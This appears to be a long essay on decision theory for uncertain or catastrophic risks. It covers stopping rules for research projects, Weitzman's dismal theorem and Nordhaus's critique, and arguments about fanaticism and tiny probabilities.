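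The best plan is to keep trying for up to 29 years, even though success takes ten years on average if it is possible at all, because the prize is worth 200 years of costs. This plan has an expected net value of 376 units, compared with about 275 for a plan to stop after ten years. But it wastes 147 units if the goal turns out to be infeasible, so it suits only those who can bear that loss.

The same figures show a limit to Cotton-Barratt's advice about doubtful goals. He says the value of working on a goal is exactly its value if it were certainly possible, multiplied by the probability that it is possible. If the goal here were certainly possible, it would be worth 950 units after costs, and half of that is 475, not 376. His rule gives too high a value here because it multiplies the costs as well as the benefit by the probability, and the costs arise whether or not the goal is possible.

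For a remedy to a catastrophe, V is the loss that success would avert on average, k × R × L. This loss was 400 units in the original worked example, which would raise the cutoff to 12.5% and bring the stopping date forward by about ten years. The cutoff also rises if V falls while the work goes on, as it may if the catastrophe comes first or people move out of harm's way.

The rule's most doubtful assumption is that λ stays constant, so that the thirtieth year of a feasible project is as promising as the first. If D is log-uniform, the returns diminish instead. Suppose that each unit of resources is worth one unit of value and success is worth 1,000, with f = 0.5 and the same range of difficulty as before. It is then best to stop after about 70 units, when the expected return on another unit falls below its value, even though the probability that the goal is feasible is still 35%. The reason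 to stop is that the goal, even if feasible, would probably take too many resources to reach, whereas under a constant λ people stop because they have almost ceased to believe it is feasible.

It makes sense to persist longer when success brings a stream of benefits instead of a single prize. Keller and colleagues give the example of health authorities testing a new drug against an established one. Suppose that the new drug, if good, is worth twice as much as the old one, that λ is 0.1 and that the authorities discount the future at 5% a year. An authority that cared only about its present patients would drop the new drug once the chance that it is good fell below 50%. Under their formula, a single authority should continue until the chance falls to 25%, because a success would also benefit all later patients. Ten authorities that shared their results and acted together should continue until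 about 4.5%. If they acted separately, however, each would rather let the others run the trials, and in the symmetric equilibrium they would all stop at 25%, just as a single authority would.

Rewards can also cause people to stop too soon. Halac and colleagues show that in a public contest with a single prize of w, contestants quit when the probability that the goal is achievable falls to c/(λw). In the example, a prize of 200 for a breakthrough worth 1,000 would raise this cutoff from 5% to 25%, and a lone contestant would quit after 11 years instead of 29. A funder can sometimes increase the chance of success by concealing whether anyone has succeeded and dividing the prize among everyone who succeeds by the deadline. Contestants then don't treat the lack of an announcement as evidence that the goal is unachievable.

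### A bad approach or a hard problem

When an approach to a problem fails, people may not know whether the approach was wrong or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) works out the best policy for this situation. In the model, a solver divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches without knowing which are valid, and can pay for a new approach at any time. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one produces a breakthrough at a fast rate if the problem is easy and at a slow rate if it is hard.

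A solver who knows how hard the problem is does best to give each approach the same amount of effort, then abandon it for good and move on to the next. When the difficulty is unknown, it is best to return to abandoned approaches. The solver works on the first approach up to some threshold, then gives the second the same amount of effort. Before starting a third, the solver returns to the first two and works on both up to a higher threshold. The threshold keeps rising as the number of approaches grows.

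In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem has an even chance of being hard, and a valid approach works twice as fast on an easy problem. The solver leaves the first approach after 1.06 units of time, when the chance that it is valid has fallen to 41% by Bayes' rule. While the second approach is failing, that chance rises to 43%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 60% to 69%, because the second failure makes it more likely that the first approach was valid but slow. A new approach costs money and looks less promising now that the problem is more likely to be hard. So the solver divides effort between the two old approaches, then starts a third at time 2.25.

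This gives research agencies a reason to keep the records and equipment from research they shelve. But the result depends on the assumption that learning whether one approach is valid doesn't change the probability that another is. Several schemes to save the same glacier could all fail for the same reason, so the failure of the second would be evidence against the first. Wu notes that the model can allow for some correlation, though probably not that much.

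Wu's solver never stops looking for new approaches if a hard problem just takes longer to solve. After enough failure, the solver becomes convinced that all the existing approaches are flawed. Since a flawed approach reveals nothing about the problem, the solver's belief about the problem's difficulty returns to its starting level, at which a new approach was worth seeking. If a hard problem is instead impossible to solve, the solver stops seeking new approaches after a maximum number.

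Even then, the solver keeps working on the old approaches, but only because effort is free in the model. A programme that has to pay for salaries and ships also needs a stopping rule, so Wu's result is a poor argument for funding a failing programme indefinitely. In the model, an entrepreneur who bears the cost of finding new approaches but shares the reward with an investor spends too long on each approach and tries too few.

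### What to test first

Researchers can often learn more from a failure than Wu's solver does, because they can ask why it happened. They can also choose which part of a project to test first. If every part has to work, it is often better to begin with the hardest. People are tempted to begin with the easy parts, but that effort is lost if the hard part fails. However, a part may seem hard only because it takes a long time. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting with whatever yields the most information per unit of time.

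One measure of this is the time an early failure would save. Steinhardt compares an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time with a hard one that takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Doing the easy task first has a 10% chance of saving 240 minutes, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard task first has a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should come first.

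This calculation assumes that a failure shows only at the end of a task. If it can show at any moment, the failure rate is a better measure. This is −ln(q)/t for a task that takes time t and succeeds with probability q. The easy task then has about 0.21 failures an hour and the hard one about 0.23, which reverses their order. In close cases like this, the order hardly matters because it changes the expected time by only a few minutes. Choosing the right order saves more time when one task is clearly both quick and likely to fail.

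For example, the Thwaites curtain may be more likely to fail for lack of treaty consent than because of its engineering. But negotiations could last for years and a tank test would take months, so it may be better to run the tank test first.

A cheap stand-in for an expensive part is even better. Steinhardt suggests replacing a difficult component with an artificially perfect version to find out how well the whole could possibly work. The simulations of Thwaites without ocean melting did this for the curtain and produced important evidence about k for no more than the cost of a modelling study.

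### Persisting against the evidence

The stopping rule assumes that the people doing the work will lower their expectations as failures accumulate. Many successful people say they did the opposite. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) ask whether this can be rational. They point out that people often abandon a long project because they lose confidence in it, not because they lack willpower. But nearly every long project has periods when the prospects look poor. Someone who always switched as soon as another option had a higher expected value would have trouble finishing a PhD.

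Morton and Paul reject the idea that a committed person should refuse to reconsider, since quitting is often the right decision. They are also wary of advising people to act as though they will succeed while doubting it, which they compare to trusting a ladder that one believes is unsound. They think the evidence often allows more than one reasonable conclusion. Within that range, someone committed to a goal may demand stronger evidence before changing their mind than they would have before committing. One disastrous grade might be enough for an undecided student to rule out English, but a student who has chosen physics should need more than one bad exam to quit.

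After the bad exam, the committed student changes how she works and keeps track of her results. If they stay bad, she eventually lowers her confidence sharply. Commitment also cannot make a goal achievable if it was hopeless from the start. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes already has compelling evidence that they will not become a world-class runner, and resolving to become one does not weaken that evidence.

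This view is harder to apply to explicit probabilities. Once someone has accepted that f = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, Bayes' rule puts the chance of feasibility after 29 years at 5%, and commitment doesn't change that. Morton and Paul prefer to state their view in terms of plain belief and do not work out a version for probabilities. People can still reasonably disagree about the inputs. A researcher who puts λ at 0.05 has a cutoff of 10% and reaches it after 44 years instead of 29, and the evidence might be compatible with either value of λ. It would be much less reasonable to settle on the lower value in year 28 because the project is about to close.

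*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the related objection that Morton and Paul don't make clear how a person's reasoning before a commitment fits with their reasoning afterwards. It does seem odd that the same failure should count for less because of a decision that doesn't affect whether the goal is feasible.

A public programme can get round this problem by letting the funder decide whether to continue. Morton and Paul hold that an impartial observer has no reason to adopt the higher standard of evidence, because the observer does not have to keep up the effort. So the researchers can keep the standard that helps them persist, while the funder judges the evidence as an outsider would. This separation would also partly protect against psychological errors about difficulty, but it fails if the funder is as committed as the researchers.

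How much persistence is reasonable also depends on how bad failure would be. Morton and Paul give the example of a low-income student who stays in a college class and fails it. He may lose his funding and have to leave college, whereas a student with family money could recover. They conclude that people with little to fall back on may do better to stay alert to signs of failure even after committing themselves. Similarly, a government that can pay for both a curtain and sea walls can wait for strong evidence before giving up on the curtain, but it should be ready to stop much sooner if the money has to come from its sea walls.

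## Losses with no known upper limit

Every calculation so far has put a number on the loss, L. For some catastrophes this is impossible because nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. An enormous loss may then dominate the expected value even if it is very unlikely. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, formalized this concern as the "dismal theorem", with climate change as his main example. He concludes that risk-averse people with limited evidence about extreme outcomes should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of consumption today for one certain extra unit in the future.

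### From an uncertain spread to an infinite price

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a time one or two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future. An extra unit matters more to people who have less, and the model sets its value to them, the marginal utility, at C^(−η), where η is their relative risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. The amount that people should give up today for one sure future unit is then

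β × E[C^(−η)]

where β discounts future benefits and E stands for the average over everything that could happen to C.

Suppose that the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation σ. The price of the sure unit is

β × exp(−ημ + η²σ²/2)

which is always finite but rises very fast with σ. With η = 2, β = 1 and μ = 0, it is 1.6 if σ is 0.5, 7.4 if σ is 1, about 3,000 if σ is 2 and about 66 million if σ is 3.

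In practice people have to estimate σ from a limited number of observations or scientific studies. In the model they do this by Bayes' rule, starting from a prior that favours no particular scale. However many observations they have, some probability remains on very large values of σ. That probability falls only as a power of σ, while the price rises faster than exponentially, so the average price over all possible values of σ is infinite.

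The forecast of C shows the same effect. Averaging over normal distributions of different widths gives a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that under a normal distribution, an outcome more than three standard deviations from the mean has a probability of only 0.13%. Under a Student-t distribution based on ten observations, the probability is 0.67%. At six standard deviations, it rises from one in a billion to about one in 15,000. More evidence thins the tail, but no finite amount thins it enough, because the rarest disasters hardly ever appear in a sample.

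The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero. It need not be high.
- The unknown spread stretches or shrinks the whole distribution of the logarithm of consumption.
- The prior probability of a very large spread falls no faster than some power of the spread, and the number of observations is finite.
- Nothing stops consumption from falling arbitrarily close to zero.

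The underlying distribution does not have to be fat-tailed. The proof holds even if that distribution has a strict lower limit, as long as people don't know how wide it is.

### The value of a life as a cap

Weitzman does not believe in a literally infinite price, and he removes it by giving consumption a floor, below which he counts people as dead. To choose the floor, he uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much extra consumption people want in return for a small risk of death. If v is this value as a multiple of consumption per person, the floor is

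[1 + (η − 1)v]^(−1/(η − 1))

With η = 2 and v = 100, which he considers plausible rough figures, the floor is about 0.01, so the calculation has to include losses of up to 99%. The price is finite for any finite v, and strictly, the theorem is that it grows without limit as v does.

But v now has to represent the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, and Weitzman thinks the best anyone can hope for is an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten. Raising v from 100 to 1,000 lowers the floor to about 0.001 and raises the marginal utility there from about 10,000 to about a million. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) adds that it is unclear whether a civilisation is worth just the sum of the lives in it, or whether people's everyday choices about risk are a legitimate basis for valuing it.

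Capping the loss can still produce usable estimates. Frank reports estimates by the economist Simon Dietz, who capped the loss at 99% of consumption in an established climate model. The average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was between $224 and $445, depending on emissions and on how the model valued future consumption. A US government estimate from the same model was about $43, although at a higher discount rate. Dietz's results still varied with the discount rate, so at this cap the tail does not outweigh all other factors.

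### An average that never settles

A simpler example shows why the cap can matter so much. Suppose a catastrophe destroys at least one unit of value, and the chance of losing more than x units is 1/x², 1/x or 1/√x. The table gives the expected loss if any loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap.

| Chance of losing more than x | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
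| 1/x² | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1/x | 7.9 | 14.8 | 21.7 | Infinite |
| 1/√x | 62 | 1,999 | 63,245 | Infinite |

If the chance of a loss greater than x falls as 1/x², the cap makes almost no difference to the expected loss. If the chance falls as 1/x, losses a thousand times larger are a thousand times rarer, so every thousandfold increase in the cap adds the same 6.9 units, and the expected loss grows without limit as the cap rises. If the chance falls as 1/√x, larger losses contribute more than smaller ones, and the expected loss depends almost entirely on the cap.

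A power-law tail does not always make the average infinite. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows this for consumption. If the chance of consumption falling below a small level C shrinks in proportion to C^a, expected marginal utility is finite when a is greater than η, the measure of risk aversion, and infinite otherwise. Strong risk aversion can make the average infinite because it turns large losses of consumption into far larger losses of utility. In Weitzman's model, the power-law tail is in the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme losses so much more likely that any positive η makes the average infinite.

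Nordhaus estimated a from ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was about 4.2, well above the 2 that Weitzman uses for η. For falls of more than 70%, however, the estimate was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75 that is probably too small because his periods overlap. A value below 2 is therefore quite possible. These disasters also struck individual countries that could still trade with the rest of the world, so they are weak evidence about a catastrophe that hits every country at once.

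### The exchange between Nordhaus and Weitzman

Nordhaus (2009) argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a later draft, he adds that physics may limit the damage. He infers from 400,000 years of ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, which he thinks rules out an infinite expected loss.

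He also objects that the theorem's utility function would justify absurd spending. Suppose deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. By that function, if η is above 1 and the impact would reduce consumption to zero, society should pay however unlikely the asteroid is, even if its probability is 10^(−1,000,000).

Another objection is that people can learn and change course. According to Rendall's (2017) summary of this objection in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a climate catastrophe would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damages, and scientists and governments that stay improbably complacent as danger signs appear.

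Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that nobody would pay an infinite amount. But he argues that truncating the distribution or changing the utility function only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on obscure details of the change. The 1/√x row of the table supports him. Still, the asteroid objection has more force than he allows. A function that justifies spending $10 trillion at any probability must be wrong somewhere, and with a very high cap it would still justify that spending at probabilities only a little less absurd.

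Weitzman's reply about learning is stronger. About 35% of the carbon dioxide that people add to the atmosphere remains after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000 years, and Weitzman knew of no technology that could remove it quickly on a large scale. By the time observations showed that a disaster was coming, it might be too late to prevent it. He accepts that waiting would be sensible for a pollutant that soon disappears, such as ozone, and that nobody has properly modelled how fast people could learn about the climate.

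Nordhaus had also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" about endless possible disasters. Weitzman answers that only about half a dozen other dangers, including pandemics and nuclear proliferation, are serious candidates, and that each may deserve its own rough calculation. The two economists' views ended up closer than this exchange suggests. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, agrees that tail events need careful analysis and finds no universal rule for when cost–benefit analysis applies.

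### How much of the theorem survives

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, shows that if people can put consumption aside with certainty, the best amount is less than everything they have, even if the first unit is infinitely valuable. Suppose that future consumption will equal present consumption, except for a 1% chance that it will be zero. With η = 2 and no discounting, the first unit put aside is infinitely valuable, but the best amount to put aside is only about 13% of present consumption. If the chance is 0.01%, the best amount is about 3%.

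Some economists conclude that the theorem is irrelevant to policy. Millner disagrees, because no climate policy can guarantee future consumption. In his extension of the model, spending on emissions cuts changes the probability of extreme warming instead. For large amounts of warming T, the probability density falls as T^(−g), where g may rise with spending, and consumption falls as T^(−γ). With η above 1, expected utility is finite only if

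g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

With γ = 2, the value in Nordhaus's climate model, and η = 2, g must exceed 3 for the expected loss to be finite. One theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, has g = 2, which is too low. If spending can raise g above 3, people should spend at least enough to do so. If it can't, the expected loss is infinite however much they spend.

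Millner has doubts about the theorem's prior, which is meant to express complete ignorance about a scale parameter. He sees no good reason to think that anything like climate sensitivity sets the scale of economic growth. Maximum entropy, another standard method for choosing a prior, gives an exponential one, which removes the power-law tail. The price in the normal example would still be infinite, because exp(η²σ²/2) grows faster than an exponential prior shrinks.

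The physics also supports the theorem less than it first appears to. A more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature, which may limit the warming possible by any given date. But this limit rises with time, and Millner thinks it absurd to assume that consumption would still be above zero if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If η is at least 1, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite.

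He does accept the criticism that the utility function is wrong. A function that stays finite at zero consumption removes the infinity, and with some reasonable parameter values the price is no longer very sensitive to the tail. But bounding each person's utility may not bound society's. In one of Millner's examples, a vanishingly small minority of extremely risk-averse people makes the total loss infinite.

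He also cites a theorem by Chichilnisky to argue that, with bounded utility, very unlikely outcomes make no difference to the choice between policies, but the theorem does not support so strong a claim. It guarantees only that some probability is small enough to ignore, and the larger the possible loss, the smaller that probability may have to be. If the bound is very high, a 1% chance of disaster could still determine the choice.

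### Which possibilities should count

In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Dethier thinks the economists Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree surprisingly little about the evidence. Both accept that warming is very unlikely to make civilisation collapse, and that nobody knows how unlikely. Nordhaus leaves such outcomes out of his calculations because nobody can put a probability on them, whereas Weitzman thinks this uncertainty is a reason to include them. Dethier calls this a methodological disagreement about which possibilities should count in policy advice, and argues that practical and ethical reasons bear on it as well as scientific ones.

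That seems right about the centre of the dispute, but part of the dispute is empirical. For example, the two disagreed about whether 22 studies of climate sensitivity were separate measurements of the same quantity, which together would narrow the tail, or rival models, which would not. A well-established upper limit on warming would also reduce the disagreement.

Dethier concludes that someone who counts climate catastrophes of unknown probability should, to be consistent, also count other catastrophes of unknown probability. These include any that the policy itself might cause, since leaving them out would make the policy look better than it is. Other dangers can also change the value of preventing a catastrophe. Removing a 1% risk to civilisation is plausibly worth much less if something else will probably destroy civilisation anyway.

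### Why a fat tail does not make a remedy work

Like Pindyck's calculation, the dismal theorem gives the value of a guarantee, in this case of one unit of future consumption, but does not address whether anyone can provide it. Nordhaus points out that the theorem contains no policy. If the harm from asteroids has a very fat tail but nobody can stop the worst impacts, the tail makes no difference to what people should do.

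Weitzman's comparison with fire insurance has the same gap, because it assumes that the insurer will pay, whereas a remedy for a catastrophe may not work. If one adviser recommends insuring a house and an equally credible one does not, Weitzman thinks the owner should lean towards insuring, because an uninsured fire costs so much more than a premium. In Rendall's version, the owner gives 60% credence to an adviser who puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and 40% to one who puts it at 1 in 1,000. If the payout is $500,000, the insurance is worth $230 a year, so it is worth buying at $200. If there were an even chance that the insurer would be bankrupt when a fire occurred, the policy would be worth only $115.

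A remedy can also fail against the largest losses, which may contribute most to the expected loss. Suppose the chance of losing more than x units is 1/x, with losses capped at 1 billion units, and a sea wall prevents every loss up to 1,000 units but no larger ones. The wall would prevent 99.9% of catastrophes but would lower the expected loss only from 21.7 to 14.8 units. If losses had no cap, the expected loss would be infinite even with the wall. In such cases the risk cut, k, is much larger than the share of the harm that the remedy prevents.

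Showing that a policy thins the tail therefore requires a separate causal argument. Dethier argues that emissions cuts do so because warming might trigger a large release of methane from the seabed at some unknown concentration of carbon dioxide, and a lower concentration makes that release less likely.

### Ranking two infinite losses

If acting and not acting both have an infinite expected loss, expected value cannot rank them. A 2% chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 50% chance of one, and the difference between two infinities is undefined.

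Rendall compares this with a well-known objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Someone who ignores the wager and goes for a hamburger still has some chance of becoming a believer, so going for a hamburger also has infinite expected value. In the same way, high emissions might devastate the planet, but cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. If those losses were infinite, both policies would have an infinite expected loss. Hardly any remedy has exactly zero risk of backfiring, so almost all of them face this problem.

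Rendall's own answer is that even human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss. Probabilities then matter again, and higher emissions are much more likely than lower ones to lead to disaster. This is the most natural solution, but the ranking of the options may depend on where losses are capped. Suppose that the chance of losing more than x is 1/√x. The wall that prevents losses up to 1,000 reduces the expected loss by about 31 units for any cap above 1,000. An attempt at a full remedy, with a 5% chance of removing the whole loss, reduces it by about 10 units if the cap is 10,000 and about 100 if the cap is 1 million. The two options are equal at a cap of about 94,000. If the chance of losing more than x is 1/x instead, the wall is better unless the cap exceeds 10^59.

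Another approach is to keep raising the cap and choose the option that eventually stays ahead. The attempt beats the wall in both cases under this "overtaking" criterion, but with the 1/x tail it wins only because of losses larger than any catastrophe could plausibly cause. Millner finds that when every policy in his model has an infinite expected loss, the only policy the criterion could select is spending all of present consumption on cutting emissions, which few people would accept as a solution.

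A decision-maker can avoid valuing the loss by comparing how likely each option is to cross some threshold. In estimates by Wagner and Weitzman that Frank reproduces, the chance of more than 6°C of warming is 11% if greenhouse gases stabilise at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and 3% if they stabilise at 550. The lower level is safer, however bad 6°C would be. This approach also requires an estimate of how far an attempt lowers the probability of crossing the threshold, which the theorem leaves out and which depends on f, s, k and h.

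However, the choice of threshold can be as arbitrary as the choice of cap. With the 1/√x tail, the chance of losing more than 500 units is 4.5%. The wall lowers it to 3.2% and the attempt only to 4.2%. The wall does not change the chance of losing more than 2,000 units, while the attempt lowers it from 2.2% to 2.1%. The comparison also leaves out cost, so a society that cared only about the probability of crossing the threshold would spend everything it had on a tiny reduction.

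Comparing probabilities is most convincing when one option is less likely than the other to exceed any given level of loss. Its expected loss before costs is then lower whatever cap is placed on losses, and people who disagree about the worst case can still agree on the ranking. Neither the wall nor the attempt meets that condition, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how large the loss could be.

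## Small chances of success and attitudes to risk

The attempt in the original worked example has a 1 in 20 chance of success, and many real proposals have much worse odds. People disagree about whether a very small chance of success should count, and about how much a cautious person should give up for it. Sometimes they disagree only because they are talking about different chances.

### Three probabilities that people confuse

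Suppose that the catastrophe in the example would kill 10 million people, and that 10,000 people contribute equally to the attempt to prevent it.

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will the catastrophe happen if nobody makes the attempt? | 50% |
| Will the whole effort succeed? | 5% |
| Will an average contributor turn failure into success? | 1 in 200,000 |

Someone who hears that the catastrophe has an even chance of happening may think that joining the effort to prevent it is low-risk, although one contributor's chance of making the difference is 100,000 times smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. Someone who focuses on that tiny chance may make the opposite mistake and dismiss the whole effort, which has a respectable 5% chance of success.

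Contributing is worthwhile here despite the odds. Success would remove 80% of a 50% risk, so an average contributor lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 500,000, which saves 20 lives on average. People who join late may achieve less. If the difficulty is log-uniform and the budget is 10 units, as in the earlier illustration, the last contributor achieves less than half as much as the average one.

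Expected value also gives a definite answer to the question of when a chance is too low. By the condition for a worthwhile attempt, the overall chance of success, f × s, has to exceed

(c/L + h) / (k × R)

If L is 1,000, the cost is 15 and there is no backfire risk, this minimum chance of success is 3.75%. For a contributor who bears a ten-thousandth of the cost, the minimum is also a ten-thousandth as large, so having a tiny individual effect is not a separate reason to refuse to contribute.

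But if the backfire risk is one in a million, the attempt needs a chance of success above 1 in 400,000, however large the loss would be. This makes attempts with very small chances of success hard to justify, because planners can rarely rule out a backfire risk that small.

### Risks of one in a million

Some people feel that a tiny probability is not worth acting on, whatever the expected value calculation shows. They often cite "Pascal's mugging", a story retold in *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022). A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value.

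*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that this worry doesn't apply to probabilities of one in a million or above, because sensible people act on such risks all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators throughout their careers. Astronomers look for planet-killing asteroids, though the chance of one hitting the Earth in a given century is between one in a million and one in ten million. People also vote in elections with more than 10 million voters, where a single vote has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive.

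Aviation is weaker evidence than it looks, because airlines make millions of flights a year, so careful training across the industry will almost certainly prevent some crashes eventually. Asteroid defence is a better comparison for a one-off remedy, since the whole programme will probably never prevent anything. The post concedes that people may spend too much on some of these precautions. But if they do, it is because the costs outweigh the benefits, not because a one-in-a-million chance is too small to count.

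Several commenters on the post think the real problem is how little people know about the probabilities. One would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance that came from long astronomical records, but not an invented figure that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Another points out that people estimate the chance that a year of AI safety research prevents a catastrophe by multiplying several guesses. With five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten, the result can vary by a factor of 100,000.

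The post's author would lower a doubtful estimate, by orders of magnitude if necessary, and then take the result at face value. That seems better than ignoring the estimate, which amounts to setting it at zero. A third commenter suggests asking whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. Pascal has no more reason to believe in this mugger than in a hidden one who would reward him for keeping his wallet. The equivalent case here is a remedy that is as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it.

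### Losing predictably

Even a well-founded long shot usually fails. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten people on average, but the rescuer knows beforehand that it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

The gamble can still be the right choice. If all 1,000 people are drowning and the sure option would save one of them at random, each person has a 0.1% chance of survival under that option and a 1% chance under the gamble. They would therefore all want the rescuer to gamble.

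In another argument, the rescuer draws one of 100 numbered balls, and everyone lives if it is ball 1. No individual has reason to care whether their lucky ball is number 1 or number 2. The rescuer could therefore reassign people, one at a time, until each ball saves ten people, and saving ten people for certain is clearly better than saving one. This argument is convincing for strangers in the water but less so when the 1,000 are a whole community. The reassignment replaces a 1% chance that the community survives with a certainty that nearly all of it dies, and people who care about the community as such may not be indifferent to that change.

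We can also break the long shot into a series of coin tosses. Suppose that someone is always indifferent between saving a number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or nobody. After seven tosses, they are indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. The rescuer's gamble has both better odds and a bigger prize than that. But the same reasoning extends to 100 tosses, which would make them indifferent between saving one person for certain and about one chance in 10^30 of saving 10^30 people.

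### Fanaticism, timidity or inconsistency

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that nearly every theory of choice under risk faces this difficulty. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on.

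| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | about 1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every swap seems to be an improvement, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. One response is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness" and which holds that the last ticket is better than the first. The alternative, which they call "timidity", is to refuse some swap even though it would lower the chance of winning only slightly and increase the prize by as much as one likes.

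The remaining option is to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who did so might pay a little for each swap, then pay again to exchange the last ticket for the first, leaving them with their original ticket and less money.

Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize has a higher expected value than a sure good if the prize is more than a trillion times as valuable. Fanaticism requires only a single tiny chance of a large enough prize, whereas Weitzman's dismal theorem relies on a fat tail to produce an unlimited price.

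For most catastrophes this is not a practical problem, because the size of the loss is roughly fixed. A one-in-a-billion chance of averting a $2 trillion loss is worth $2,000. Human extinction is different because the future it would destroy might be enormous. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives a simple version of the calculation. A donation to a malaria charity has a 90% chance of saving ten children who would each live another 70 years, so it is worth 630 years of life. The same money might instead lower the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. If humanity could otherwise have 9 billion billion years of life ahead of it, that reduction is worth 9,000 years.

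Timidity is harder to accept when other people's lives are at stake than when a person is choosing about their own lifespan, where it is perhaps sensible. In *Summary*, Francis changes the devil's offer so that each swap saves ten times as many lives, and refusing a swap then seems plainly wrong.

Beckstead and Thomas add an argument in small steps. A machine has a 10% chance of running, and if it runs it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer could modify it to save 10,000, except that one run in 100 would save only 999, which is surely an improvement. The next modification raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998. After 1,000 such modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may rank this no higher than the original machine, which would imply that at least one modification was not an improvement.

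Timid rankings can also depend on things nobody can affect. If value has an upper limit, many good lives in a distant galaxy might already have brought the universe close to it, and helping people on Earth would then add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even less plausible for losses, such as those in a catastrophe. Someone timid about losses would sometimes accept a vastly worse disaster to make disaster very slightly less likely.

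Fanaticism has strange consequences of its own. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 units of value if that is the first toss, 4 if it is the second, 8 if it is the third and so on. Each possible result adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A fanatic who had just won a prize in this game, however large, would swap it for the chance to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar games exist for every fanatical theory, including those that reject expected value. A fanatic would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward.

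### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts fanaticism on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Harris's *Summary* illustrates the view with a donor who has £1,500. One charity would use it for mosquito nets and probably save a life. The other wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic would support the second project if it still had a much higher expected value.

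Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism, besides refusing attractive trades like the devil's, must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices may also depend on events in ancient Egypt, for the same reason that they may depend on distant galaxies. And they will often fail to rank two gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more.

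These problems are real, and they make it hard to defend any fixed limit below which probabilities stop mattering, but they are a much weaker reason to fund the second charity. Suppose success would be worth 10^20 times as much as saving a life, and the project would certainly succeed if it were feasible. If the chance that it is feasible is 1 in 10^10, the project is worth 10 billion lives. If the chance is 1 in 10^30, it is worth a ten-billionth of a life. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for a project that is probably impossible, so even a fanatic who knows how much success would be worth doesn't know whether to fund it.

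### Ignoring tiny probabilities

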